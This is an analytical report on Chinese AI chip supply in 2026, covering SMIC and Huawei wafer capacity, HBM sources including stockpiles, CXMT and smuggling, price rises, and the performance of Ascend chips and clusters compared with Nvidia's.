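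SMIC reported a total capacity of about 1.1 million wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, measured in 200-millimetre equivalents. That equals roughly 490,000 of the larger 300-millimetre wafers, and most of them carry simpler chips. SMIC was using 93.7% of its capacity that quarter (TrendForce, *China's Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch*, 2026) and raising its prices (James, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, 2026). But demand for power-management and other supporting chips drove much of this, so these figures are weak evidence about the lines that make AI dies.

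For those lines, Patel and colleagues estimated a capacity of 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, which they called conservative. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a much lower figure from Nikkei, whose sources said in February 2026 that China as a whole was making fewer than 20,000 such wafers a month. They said the plan was to reach 100,000 within one to two years, and some mentioned another 500,000 by 2030.

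The figures may differ partly because Nikkei's is for output, while SemiAnalysis counts capacity, which can include new machines not yet in full use. But Tom's Hardware puts combined capacity for a wider group of processes, 22 nm and below, at only 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025. If that is right, 45,000 for the most advanced of these processes alone looks high.

Some of the growth should come from factories outside SMIC. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that one plant dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would begin production by the end of the year and two more in 2026. According to TrendForce's account (2025), the three plants could eventually make more than SMIC's comparable lines did at the time. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei owns and operates these factories, though Tom's Hardware calls the ownership unclear. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment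 in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, has also reportedly begun 7 nm production, but heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* mentions only several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Hua Hong group on government orders, according to Ahmad and Wagner. Export controls aimed at SMIC alone will be less effective once other companies can run its processes.

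The chipmaking machines may be the hardest part of the expansion. Chinese companies stockpiled equipment before each round of controls, and Patel and colleagues note that Japan and the Netherlands often matched American rules six months late or not at all. When Patel and colleagues wrote, ASML could still ship its NXT:1980 machines, which can print 7 nm chips with multi-patterning, to China and even to some SMIC sites. Sources in a Bloomberg report republished by Gulf News, however, called reported plans to triple Chinese chip production in 2026 unrealistic, partly because yields were underwhelming.

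### Whether logic dies still limit output

Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC would have enough capacity for Huawei's Ascend chips by the end of 2025, and that HBM would become the tighter limit. They write that at most 20,000 wafers a month could supply "millions" of dies per month, but it would take about a year to make that many. At 14 to 32 good 910C dies per wafer, 240,000 wafers a year would yield about 3.4 to 7.7 million dies, which is still far more than Huawei has used in any year.

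Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s and 430,000 910Cs in 2026. At the pessimistic yields in the table, and with a quarter of the dies lost in packaging, the 950s need about 4,700 wafers a month and the 910Cs up to 6,700, depending on how many TSMC dies are left. The maximum total of 11,400 is a quarter of the capacity that SemiAnalysis estimated for the end of 2025, but more than half of the output that Nikkei's sources described. The comparison uses earlier capacity because chips finished in 2026 spent up to eight months in production.

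Huawei's Kirin phone chips are made on the same production lines as its AI chips. Every 10 million Kirin chips take about 2,600 wafers a month, and Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year. Patel and colleagues think that Huawei could make fewer phone chips and use the wafers for AI, since other Chinese phone makers can still buy from TSMC. But they acknowledge that small phone chips made better business sense while yields on large dies were poor. Giving up phone sales would be expensive for Huawei, though the government might want it to do so.

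Chip designers other than Huawei are also competing for SMIC's wafers. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) consider that capacity a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. Cambricon alone wanted to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026, and its largest dies require many wafers at a 20% yield. SMIC could therefore have enough capacity for Huawei, if it serves Huawei first, but not for the whole industry.

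JP Morgan's forecast leaves much less room than SemiAnalysis's. The bank expects Chinese factories to make 800,000 to 850,000 dies for Huawei in 2026, counted as if each measured 700 square millimetres, and another 300,000 to 350,000 for Cambricon. Huawei's share would have the same total area as about 1.4 million dies of the 950's size, enough for some 720,000 chips. Even without packaging losses, that would fall short of Huawei's reported 2026 target of 750,000 of the 950PR, the cheaper version of the 950.

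The 950PR also provides some evidence that memory is not the only problem. Epoch AI thinks the chip probably uses ordinary DRAM instead of HBM, yet Tom's Hardware reports that the chip's price has risen by about 20% and that production will probably fall short of demand. A shortage of HBM cannot directly explain that. A shortage of logic dies or packaging could, although Huawei's substitute memory may be scarce too.

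HBM supply probably limits production of the Huawei chips that need it, but SemiAnalysis's estimate of how many Huawei could make with unlimited HBM is doubtful. Patel and colleagues estimated more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. Those chips would need 10 million logic dies, which would take 26,000 wafers a month at a 40% yield or 35,000 at 30%. If China was making fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers a month in total, Huawei would run out of logic dies long before it reached 5 million chips. Extra HBM would still raise output, but by much less than the estimate implies.

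## Supplying the memory

Huawei bought most of the HBM in its AI chips abroad before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. It now has four sources: foreign HBM it stockpiled before the controls, HBM from Chinese makers, smuggled HBM, and slower memory that Chinese factories can make in large quantities. Epoch AI matches each source to the Huawei chip that can use it. The last column below multiplies Epoch AI's estimates by the memory in each chip.

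| Memory source | Huawei chip | Chips in 2026 | Memory in those chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign stockpile | Ascend 910C, 128 GB | 430,000 | 55 million GB |
| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT, 96 GB | 240,000 | 23 million GB |
| Smuggled HBM | Ascend 950DT, 96 GB | 80,000 | 8 million GB |
| Slower memory | Ascend 950PR, 128 GB | 750,000 | 96 million GB |

By these estimates, nearly three-quarters of the HBM in Huawei's 2026 chips is foreign, and most of that comes from a stockpile it cannot legally refill.

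### From DRAM dies to a finished stack

In an ordinary computer, DRAM dies lie side by side on a small circuit board and exchange data with the processor over 64 data lines. An HBM maker stacks eight or more dies and gives the stack far more lines. A stack of the newest generation, HBM4, has 2,048 lines and carries up to 2 terabytes (TB) a second, twice as much as HBM3, according to *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026). Each die uses only some of the lines, but the dies work independently, so all the lines can carry data at once. HBM2E, HBM3 and HBM3E preceded HBM4, in that order.

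The maker processes DRAM wafers much as it would for ordinary memory, but also cuts deep, narrow holes into the silicon, insulates them and fills them with metal. These vertical wires, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), will carry signals and power between the dies. Manufacturers can form them before, during or after making the circuits, and *3D MPSoC with On-Chip Cache Support* (2025) compares the three sequences.

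Next the maker glues the wafer to a carrier and grinds it down from the back to about 50 micrometres, roughly half the thickness of a sheet of paper. It cuts the thinned wafer into dies, stacks them on a base die that passes data to and from the processor, and joins the layers with tiny solder bumps. The gaps between layers need a filling that conducts heat. TrendForce reports that MR-MUF, a common filling method, conducts heat about twice as well as its rival, NCF, and that this affects production speed and yield.

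### Why HBM takes so many wafers

One bad layer usually ruins a whole stack, including the good dies in it. If each layer has a probability p of working after bonding, and failures are independent, a stack of n layers works with probability:

Stack yield = pⁿ

If 99% of layers work, 92% of eight-layer memory stacks work. That share falls to 66% if 95% of layers work, and to 43% if 90% do. With twelve layers and 90% of layers working, only 28% of stacks work. Makers test dies before stacking them, but thinning and bonding can damage dies that passed.

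HBM dies also hold less data for their size, partly because the TSVs and the extra data lines take up room. *hbm packaging bottleneck*, an unsigned web page, quotes Micron's chief executive as telling investors in December 2025 that a gigabyte of HBM3E takes about three times the wafer capacity of a gigabyte of DDR5, the current standard memory for computers. The page also cites *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025), which reports that SK Hynix fits 0.296 gigabits into a square millimetre of ordinary DDR4 and 0.16 into one of HBM3. This difference in density accounts for a factor of about 1.85 in the threefold gap. Lower yields probably explain much of the rest, although the two comparisons involve different generations of memory.

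Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E meets specifications, compared with about 70% of SK Hynix's, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). If the stacks have eight layers and every failure happens in stacking, a 25% yield means that about 84% of layers work, and a 70% yield means about 96%. A modest weakness in each layer can therefore ruin most of CXMT's stacks. At a 25% yield, CXMT needs nearly three times as many wafers as SK Hynix to make the same number of good stacks, even if it fits as many dies on each wafer.

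Equipment seems a smaller obstacle than yield. Patel and colleagues write that CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024. American rules restrict the best bonding machines for HBM3, but CXMT can run older ones more slowly without much extra cost, and in September 2025 it could still buy leading TSV equipment from Japanese suppliers. Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu are building their own lines to stack CXMT's dies, so CXMT does not have to develop every step itself.

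### The foreign stockpile

Samsung sold 11.4 million HBM stacks directly to China, according to Patel and colleagues. It shipped 7 million of them in December 2024, between the announcement of the American controls on the 2nd and the deadline for full compliance on the 31st. Samsung had failed to get into the supply chains of Western AI chips and instead sold to Chinese customers, who passed the memory on to Huawei. Other suppliers and indirect shipments brought the total to about 13 million stacks.

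Most of these were eight-layer HBM2E stacks of 16 GB each. A 910C has 128 GB of memory, or eight such stacks, so before any losses the stockpile was enough for:

13 million ÷ 8 ≈ 1.6 million chips

Huawei did not get all of it, had used much of it by 2026, and loses stacks whenever a package fails. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stacks and that 80% of its packages work. It also estimates that in late 2024 and 2025 Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs. What was left follows from those figures:

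Huawei's share: 13 million × 0.80 = 10.4 million stacks

Stacks in working chips: (300,000 × 4) + (610,000 × 8) = 6.08 million

Stacks used, including failed packages: 6.08 million ÷ 0.80 = 7.6 million

Stacks left for 2026: 10.4 million − 7.6 million = 2.8 million

910Cs they can supply: 2.8 million ÷ 8 × 0.80 = 280,000

Epoch AI raises this to 430,000 because it believes smuggled HBM went into about 150,000 of the 910Cs made in 2025, which left more of the stockpile unused.

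The remainder is the difference between two much larger numbers, so small errors in either change it a lot. The estimate of enough stacks for 280,000 more 910Cs falls to 150,000 if Huawei received 70% of the stacks and rises to about 410,000 if it received 90%. It falls to 215,000 if the packaging yield was 75%, as CSIS's estimate for the 910C implies.

The starting figure of 13 million stacks is also in doubt. Epoch AI treats it as purchases from the last few months of 2024, but Patel and colleagues describe it as everything China had procured. If it includes the memory for all of Huawei's 2024 chips, less was left. If every 2024 chip was a 910B with four stacks, Patel and colleagues' shipment figures for both years and Epoch AI's two 80% assumptions leave enough memory for only about 60,000 910Cs. Patel and colleagues also expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. The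 430,000 figure is therefore more likely to be too high than too low. Huawei had no 910Cs left to sell by late August 2026, which fits a nearly empty memory stockpile but does not show how many chips the stockpile had supplied.

Huawei cannot use the old stacks in the 950DT. That chip has room for four stacks, and its 96 GB version needs 24 GB in each. It also needs about 1 TB a second from each stack, which requires HBM3 or better.

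### HBM from CXMT and XMC

CXMT had 10% of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, which made it the fourth-largest supplier, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported by Reuters. It has plenty of DRAM wafers but has only begun to use them for HBM. SemiAnalysis, whose estimates Epoch AI adopts, puts CXMT's HBM production at 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028.

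Multiplying a year-end rate by twelve would greatly overstate that year's supply, because CXMT reaches the rate only in December. Epoch AI also allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the AI chip that uses it. Chips completed in 2026 therefore contain memory from wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026, when it was making far fewer than 30,000 a month. The third column below is calculated as if production grows steadily from each year-end rate to the next, starting from zero at the end of 2024.

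| Year | Wafers a month at year-end | Wafers that reach finished chips during the year | Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30,000 | about 105,000 | 75% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | about 385,000 | 70% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | about 725,000 | 65% |

Production of 30,000 wafers a month throughout 2026 would total 360,000, more than three times the figure in the table. Epoch AI finds that the two timing adjustments cut its 2026 estimate by a factor of four, so its own figure must be nearer 90,000.

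Huawei's share falls because Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are increasing production of their own chips. Cambricon's next chip, the 690, will have 196 GB of HBM3, according to a securities firm's report cited by the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 in *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价* (2026). Each 690 would take as much HBM as two of the smaller 950DTs. Epoch AI also counts XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker, and assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and supplies all of it to Huawei. With XMC included, the wafers available to Huawei would still grow about sixfold from 2026 to 2028.

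On that schedule, Chinese HBM could almost replace the stockpile in 2027. Even without better yields, Huawei's domestic supply would rise from 23 million GB to about 80 million GB, close to the 86 million GB, from all sources, that its 2026 chips use. If CXMT fell a year behind, Huawei would have only the 23 million GB plus whatever it could smuggle. In these estimates, Huawei's 2027 output of HBM-based chips depends more on how fast CXMT expands than on anything else.

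In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips implies about 1.4 million CXMT stacks, if a fifth of the packages again fail. The two estimates nearly match in total capacity. Two million stacks of 16 GB, the size the 910C uses, hold 32 million GB, and 1.4 million stacks of 24 GB hold 34 million GB. But both estimates rely on SemiAnalysis's view of CXMT, so they are not independent.

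SemiAnalysis has also become more optimistic about CXMT's total capacity. Patel and colleagues expected 257,000 DRAM wafers a month in 2026 and 490,000 in 2030. Epoch AI uses later SemiAnalysis figures, in which HBM takes 8.6% of CXMT's wafers in 2026 and 20% in 2028. These imply a total of about 350,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 500,000 in 2028. Patel and colleagues thought that China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half of CXMT's wafers, but CXMT lacked the equipment to convert ordinary DRAM lines, and its yields were too low.

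Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 million stacks from 90,000 wafers implies a yield of roughly 30%, the top of the range Reuters reported, if CXMT matches SK Hynix's HBM3 density. At that density, a 24-gigabit die measures 150 square millimetres, and a wafer holds enough dies for about 52 eight-layer stacks. Epoch AI's estimate works out to about 16 stacks per wafer. If CXMT's dies are larger than SK Hynix's, it would need a higher yield to produce that many.

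Timing is a more serious problem for the 2026 estimate. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities, but in late October Reuters reported that CXMT had sent samples to several chip designers and expected to start limited production within two months. With a five-month lag, memory from a wafer started in November reaches finished chips in April. If HBM3E is CXMT's first product good enough for the 950DT, very few 2026 chips can contain it, and the estimate of 240,000 is much too high. If CXMT was already making usable HBM3 in the first half of the year, the estimate could still be right. One of Reuters' sources said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests, which should be sufficient for the 950DT.

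Huawei's specifications suggest that its suppliers struggle to make tall memory stacks. Huawei lists the 950DT with either 144 GB or 96 GB of memory at the same bandwidth. A 144 GB chip with one failed stack would have 108 GB and lose a quarter of its bandwidth, so Epoch AI concludes that the 96 GB version uses four eight-layer stacks instead of four twelve-layer ones. Epoch AI considers CXMT more likely to be mass-producing the eight-layer stacks.

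By 2030, CXMT could start ten times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026 if it triples its DRAM capacity and raises HBM's share from about 9% to more than 30%. Epoch AI also considers an optimistic case in which China as a whole starts 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM, an eighteenfold increase. Analysts it cites expect a total of about 1.4 million DRAM wafers a month.

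### How much HBM smugglers bring in

No one has published a count of smuggled HBM. Epoch AI derives its estimate from the monthly revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory that are allegedly involved in the smuggling. It attributes revenue above their normal level to smuggling, converts it into memory at $15 per GB and assigns 80% to Huawei. The result is enough for the 150,000 910Cs in 2025 and 80,000 950DTs in 2026. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative.

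Assuming the same packaging losses as before, those chips correspond to about $450 million of extra revenue in 2025 and $180 million in 2026. This estimate may be too high, because some of that revenue may have come from legal sales, or too low, because smugglers may also use other suppliers. By September 2025, Patel and colleagues, who had publicised the two distributors' role, believed that the distributors' revenue had returned to normal and that this channel had closed, though they thought others might exist.

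The price matters just as much. At $15 per GB, a 24 GB stack costs $360. *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says* (Stan, 2026) relays a November investigation by The Information, in which a Shenzhen broker said that a unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit means one stack, the price has risen roughly tenfold. Middlemen probably keep much of the increase, so distributors' prices may have risen less. But even if distributors' prices only tripled, the same revenue would buy memory for just 27,000 or so 950DTs.

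The Information described the full extent of the trade as unclear, and the technology site TechRadar, which Stan quotes, pointed out that the November report relied on anonymous dealers and gave no shipment volumes. Many stacks arrive cracked or warped, so even a reliable count of shipments would overstate the usable supply. Samsung and SK Hynix said they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020.

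Epoch AI tested an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers supply to it. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion even at $15 per GB, and Epoch AI considers that amount of smuggling implausibly large. Smuggling can add noticeably to Huawei's output, but it probably cannot replace a working domestic HBM industry.

### The Ascend 950PR and slower memory

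Huawei designed the 950PR so that half of the chips it planned for 2026 would not need scarce HBM. The 950PR has the same logic dies as the 950DT, but its memory delivers only 1.6 TB a second, compared with 4 TB for the 950DT and twice the 950PR's rate for the older 910C. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM in phones, which CXMT was already making in volume at the start of 2026. China Daily's *CXMT surging forward in memory race* (2026) reports that a flagship smartphone uses CXMT's LPDDR6, one of the earliest commercial uses of the newest generation of LPDDR.

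The evidence that the 950PR does not use HBM is indirect. A purported photograph of the chip shows memory modules too far from the logic dies to be HBM, and Huawei was already mass-producing it in the first quarter of 2026, when CXMT had very little HBM to offer. Huawei describes the memory in both versions as its own kind of HBM (HiBL 1.0 in the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 in the 950DT) and has not said who makes it, according to Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Epoch AI says CXMT may have designed a custom memory for Huawei that falls between LPDDR and HBM.

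Slow memory slows a chip less during prefill than during decode, when the chip rereads the model for every token. When serving one user with an 80 GB model, the 950PR can produce at most 20 tokens a second, compared with at most 50 for the 950DT. Huawei therefore sells the 950PR for prefill and reserves its HBM for the 950DT, which handles decode and training.

Replacing the memory in 750,000 950PRs with the same amount of HBM would take 96 million GB, about four times what Epoch AI expects Chinese makers to supply to Huawei in 2026. Patel and colleagues had dismissed LPDDR and similar memory as unsuitable for leading language models and for serving them on a large scale, but they were writing about chips that handle both prompts and decode. Dividing the work between two kinds of chip avoids only part of the problem, because every answer still needs decode. Once a data centre has enough 950PRs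 for its prompts, adding more does little to increase the number of users it can serve.

Huawei's plans for its AI chips up to 2029 include no further designs of this kind, though Epoch AI notes that a severe enough shortage could change those plans. Even Nvidia is reducing the memory in its next flagship chip because HBM is expensive and scarce.

### The price rises of September 2026

By September 2026, Huawei and its domestic rivals had sharply raised their prices, according to three unnamed people cited by Reuters. A 950DT then cost more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000.

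| Chip | Earlier price | Price in September 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | 170,000–210,000 yuan in July, judging by the increase | more than 250,000 yuan | 20–50% |
| Ascend 950PR | about 60,000 yuan in January | more than 80,000 yuan | about 30% |
| Ascend 910C | about 90,000 yuan in January | more than 110,000 yuan | about 20% |
| Cambricon 690 | not reported | not reported | 20–30% since July |

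Two smaller chipmakers, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, made similar price increases. 华尔街见闻 reports that Cambricon told a Chinese newspaper it had published no news of a price rise and warned investors against rumours, but this statement did not quite rule out a rise.

Reuters' sources blamed the cost of HBM, which Chinese buyers were getting on the grey market for several times the price elsewhere. This explanation fits the 950DT well, since its four stacks would cost $16,000, more than 40% of the chip's price, at the $4,000 a unit that the Shenzhen broker quoted in November. It fits the other two Huawei chips less well, because the 950PR probably contains no HBM and most of the 910C's memory came from a stockpile that Huawei bought in 2024 at much lower prices. Huawei could charge more for those two mainly because buyers had few alternatives, although ordinary DRAM has also become scarce as memory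 makers devote more wafers to HBM.

Suppliers also changed who got their chips. Iluvatar doubled its planned 2026 deliveries to ByteDance to 100,000 chips and gave ByteDance chips that Iluvatar had meant to use itself, one of the sources said. Foreign suppliers seem unlikely to ease the shortage soon, since Micron expects the worldwide memory market to remain tight beyond 2027.

In November, The Information reported that Huawei had asked some customers to find their own HBM. According to Stan's summary, Huawei had also told some customers that its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory. The report does not give the number of customers Huawei asked. If it is accurate, Huawei does not expect CXMT to meet its needs in 2027, when Huawei plans to release the 960 series. The estimates based on Chinese HBM alone would then leave out foreign memory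 that Huawei is counting on.

The request also suggests that memory, rather than logic dies, limits Huawei's output, because a company short of logic dies would gain little from customers who brought their own memory. China's government also gave memory priority in trade talks in 2025. According to Patel and colleagues, it asked American officials to relax the controls on HBM but not to expand access to TSMC or lithography machines.

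## How Chinese AI chips perform, singly and in large systems

Huawei's shortages affect both the design of its chips and how many it can make. The table compares its three main chips of 2026 with four of Nvidia's. Speeds are peak dense rates in PFLOPS, and "none" means the chip has no hardware for that format.

| Chip | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
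| Ascend 910C | 0.78 | none | none | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | over 110,000 yuan ($16,000) |
| Ascend 950PR | 0.49 | 0.92 | 1.78 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | over 80,000 yuan ($12,000) |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.55 | 1.03 | 2.01 | 96 or 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | over 250,000 yuan ($37,000) |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 0.30 | none | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | – |
| Nvidia H100 | 0.99 | 1.98 | none | 80 GB | 3.3 TB/s | – |
| Nvidia H200 | 0.99 | 1.98 | none | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | – |
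| Nvidia B300 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s | about $40,000 (assumed) |

The table gives the fastest listed version of each chip. Lockwood, who collects hardware specifications, took the figures for the 950 from Huawei's technical white paper. The 910C's speed is calculated from Xu's speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), which gives 300 PFLOPS for a system of 384 chips. The 910C's memory figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. The Huawei prices are September 2026 quotes reported by Reuters. Nvidia does not publish prices, so the B300 price is Epoch AI's assumption.

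### How the ranking depends on the measure

The B300 is about 6.75 times as fast as the 950DT at FP4 and about 4.5 times as fast at FP8, but its memory bandwidth is only twice as high. Memory bandwidth matters more for generating text than for training models, so a company that mainly generates text would lose much less by using 950DTs than one that trains models.

The 950PR calculates faster than the H20 but reads its memory more slowly. Huawei sells the 950PR on a card called the Atlas 350, in a slower version with 1.4 TB/s of bandwidth. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026), Huawei claims that the card's 1.56 PFLOPS at FP4 is 2.87 times the H20's speed. But the H20 cannot calculate in FP4, and 2.87 is the ratio of the two chips' FP16 speeds (425 to 148 TFLOPS). The H20 reads its memory about 2.9 times as fast as the card does. The Atlas 350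 should therefore be better at processing long prompts and the H20 at producing answers. TrendForce relays a claim that the 950PR generates multimodal output up to 60% faster than the H20, which is a much smaller advantage than its lead in calculation speed. The card also draws about 1.5 times as much power as the H20.

How the 950DT compares with the B300 per dollar depends on its price. Epoch AI assumed that a 950DT would cost about $20,000, half as much as a B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much FP4 speed per dollar, but both chips offer 0.2 GB/s of bandwidth per dollar. In September, Reuters reported a price of $37,000 for the 950DT. At that price, it offers only 0.11 GB/s per dollar, and the B300 offers about six times as much FP4 speed per dollar. The older 910C comes closer to the B300 in bandwidth, with nearly 0.2 GB/s per dollar, but it has sold out.

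These ratios compare the two companies' products, but most Chinese buyers cannot legally buy a B300 for $40,000. A costly 950DT may still be the best chip they can get.

### Why the 950 scores below the 910C

On the export-control measure, total processing performance (TPP), the newer chip is about 30% weaker:

910C: 781 TFLOPS × 16 bits ≈ 12,500

950DT: 547 TFLOPS × 16 bits ≈ 8,750

The main reason is that the 950 has 40% less logic silicon, probably because smaller dies give SMIC better yields. Huawei also used some of the remaining area for features that TPP doesn't measure, including hardware that makes the chip easier to program.

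The 950DT is still faster for many users because their models use shorter number formats, and TPP largely cancels out the speed gained from these. The 910C has to run an FP8 model at its FP16 speed of 0.78 PFLOPS, whereas the 950DT runs it at 1.03 PFLOPS. With an FP4 model, the 950DT is about 2.6 times as fast as the 910C. The 910C is faster only for work that needs 16-bit numbers.

The 950DTs in Huawei's systems are slower than the one in the table. Huawei's product page for the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a large system of linked chips, gives 58.8 PFLOPS at FP8 for a cabinet of 64 chips, or 0.92 per chip. Huawei's eight-chip server, the Atlas 650E, reaches 6.43 PFLOPS, or 0.80 per chip. These speeds match those of the versions Lockwood lists with 32 and 28 working cores; the full design has 36. Both products also have the smaller 96 GB memory.

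Huawei is probably salvaging dies with faulty cores, which gives it more chips but makes some of them slower. A 32-core 950DT counts as 0.46 H100e and a 28-core one as 0.41, while Epoch AI uses 0.505 for every 950.

### Software and utilization

No chip runs at its peak speed for long, because its arithmetic units have to wait for memory, for other chips and for badly scheduled work. The share of peak speed that a program achieves is called utilization, and it depends heavily on software. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test that ran two inference programs on the same Nvidia system. At a similar speed for each user, one produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip and the other 9,228. This nearly fivefold difference is as large as the FP8 gap between the B300 and the 950DT.

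Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, has an advantage because leading AI companies have spent years finding its weak points, which Nvidia then fixes in software or in the next chip. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018, and Epoch AI considers it years behind.

Part of the difficulty came from the hardware. Earlier Ascend chips applied one instruction to a whole block of numbers at a time (SIMD), so programmers had to arrange their data to suit the chip. With CUDA, programmers write instructions for a single thread, and the hardware runs them in thousands of threads at once (SIMT), even when the data is scattered. The Ascend 950 supports both methods. It can also fetch memory in pieces of 128 bytes instead of 512, which wastes less bandwidth when data is scattered.

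Huawei is trying to get outside developers to improve CANN. It planned to spend 15 billion yuan ($2.1 billion) a year for five years on its developer community and open-source computing, according to IEEE ComSoc. Huawei (2026) announced that it had made all of CANN open source and that CANN supports PyTorch, Triton and vLLM, which AI developers already use. DeepSeek has contributed DeepGEMM-Ascend, a library that lets developers use the same Python interface for Nvidia and Huawei chips, 虎嗅网 reports, so they have less code to rewrite when they switch.

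But each Chinese chip designer has its own programming tools, so work on Ascend does little for users of other domestic chips. Gao Linli, a senior vice-president at the chip designer Moore Threads, said adapting to each vendor's tools costs developers too much, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026).

### Serving and training models on Ascend

The best-known independent measurement comes from DeepSeek, whose researchers found that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. The 910C is rated at 79% of the H100's FP16 speed and has nearly the same memory bandwidth. If the researchers ran both chips at FP16, the 910C's relative performance was about a quarter lower than the rated speeds imply. If they ran the H100 at FP8, the 910C did better than the ratings imply, because its rated speed is 39% of the H100's FP8 speed. The finding concerns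 inference, although McGuire cites it to support a claim about training.

Training has gone worse. DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers. It went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI, which treats the episode as evidence of immature software. Unreliable chips or links could also have contributed, because when one chip fails in a large training run, all the others wait while operators replace it and restart from the last saved copy. During inference, a failed chip interrupts only the requests it was handling.

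Most of the 2026 evidence is about inference. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and they would cost about 40 billion yuan ($6 billion) at September's price, so delivery may take a long time. According to the same article, DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories still train largely on Nvidia chips but use more domestic chips to run the finished models.

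Commercial use of Ascend systems is growing. Huawei had installed more than 1,000 of its 910C systems by September 2026, up from about 300 a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each has its full 384 chips, they contain at least 384,000 910Cs. Huawei also planned to start renting out clusters of 950s on 30 September in China and 30 November elsewhere, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026).

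ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reports that a 1-billion-yuan 950DT cluster for foreign customers began operating in southern China in November. Even if Huawei and its partners had spent all of that on chips, they would have bought fewer than 4,000 at September's price. These installations show that customers can run useful services on Ascend, but they provide little evidence about training a leading model. Epoch AI notes that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can.

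### Linking 384 or 8,192 chips

Huawei tries to compensate for weaker chips by joining more of them with fast links. Engineers call a group of chips on the fastest network a scale-up domain. Nvidia's current domain is a rack of 72 chips, each of which can send 900 GB/s to the others. Each chip can send only 100 GB/s outside the rack, so Nvidia's software is designed to keep the heaviest communication inside it.

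Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 910C chips across 16 racks at 400 GB/s per chip. It has 300 PFLOPS of FP16 compute, nearly twice the 162 PFLOPS of a rack of 72 B300s, but uses more than five times as many chips. Lockwood gives a price of $8.2 million, or about $21,000 per chip including the network and other equipment.

Both systems are non-blocking, meaning that all their chips can send data at full speed at the same time. Huawei cannot maintain this with thousands of chips. Its 8,192-chip design has three levels: 64 chips in a cabinet, 16 cabinets in a pod of 1,024 chips, and eight pods joined by another layer of switches. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections, but data going to a distant pod crosses several shared links that may be congested.

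Huawei advertises 2 TB/s of bandwidth per chip, or 1 TB/s in each direction. This is the rate at which a chip can put data onto the network, but how fast the data arrives depends on other traffic. Bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the system can send data to the other half, would be a better test, but Huawei does not publish it.

Mixture-of-experts models suit this arrangement. They consist of many small sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Spreading the experts over many chips leaves each chip with less to store and read, which helps when individual chips are weak. The messages between chips are numerous but tiny (96% are two bytes long, according to Huawei), so response time matters more than the capacity of each link. The longer routes are a greater handicap for models that exchange large blocks of data.

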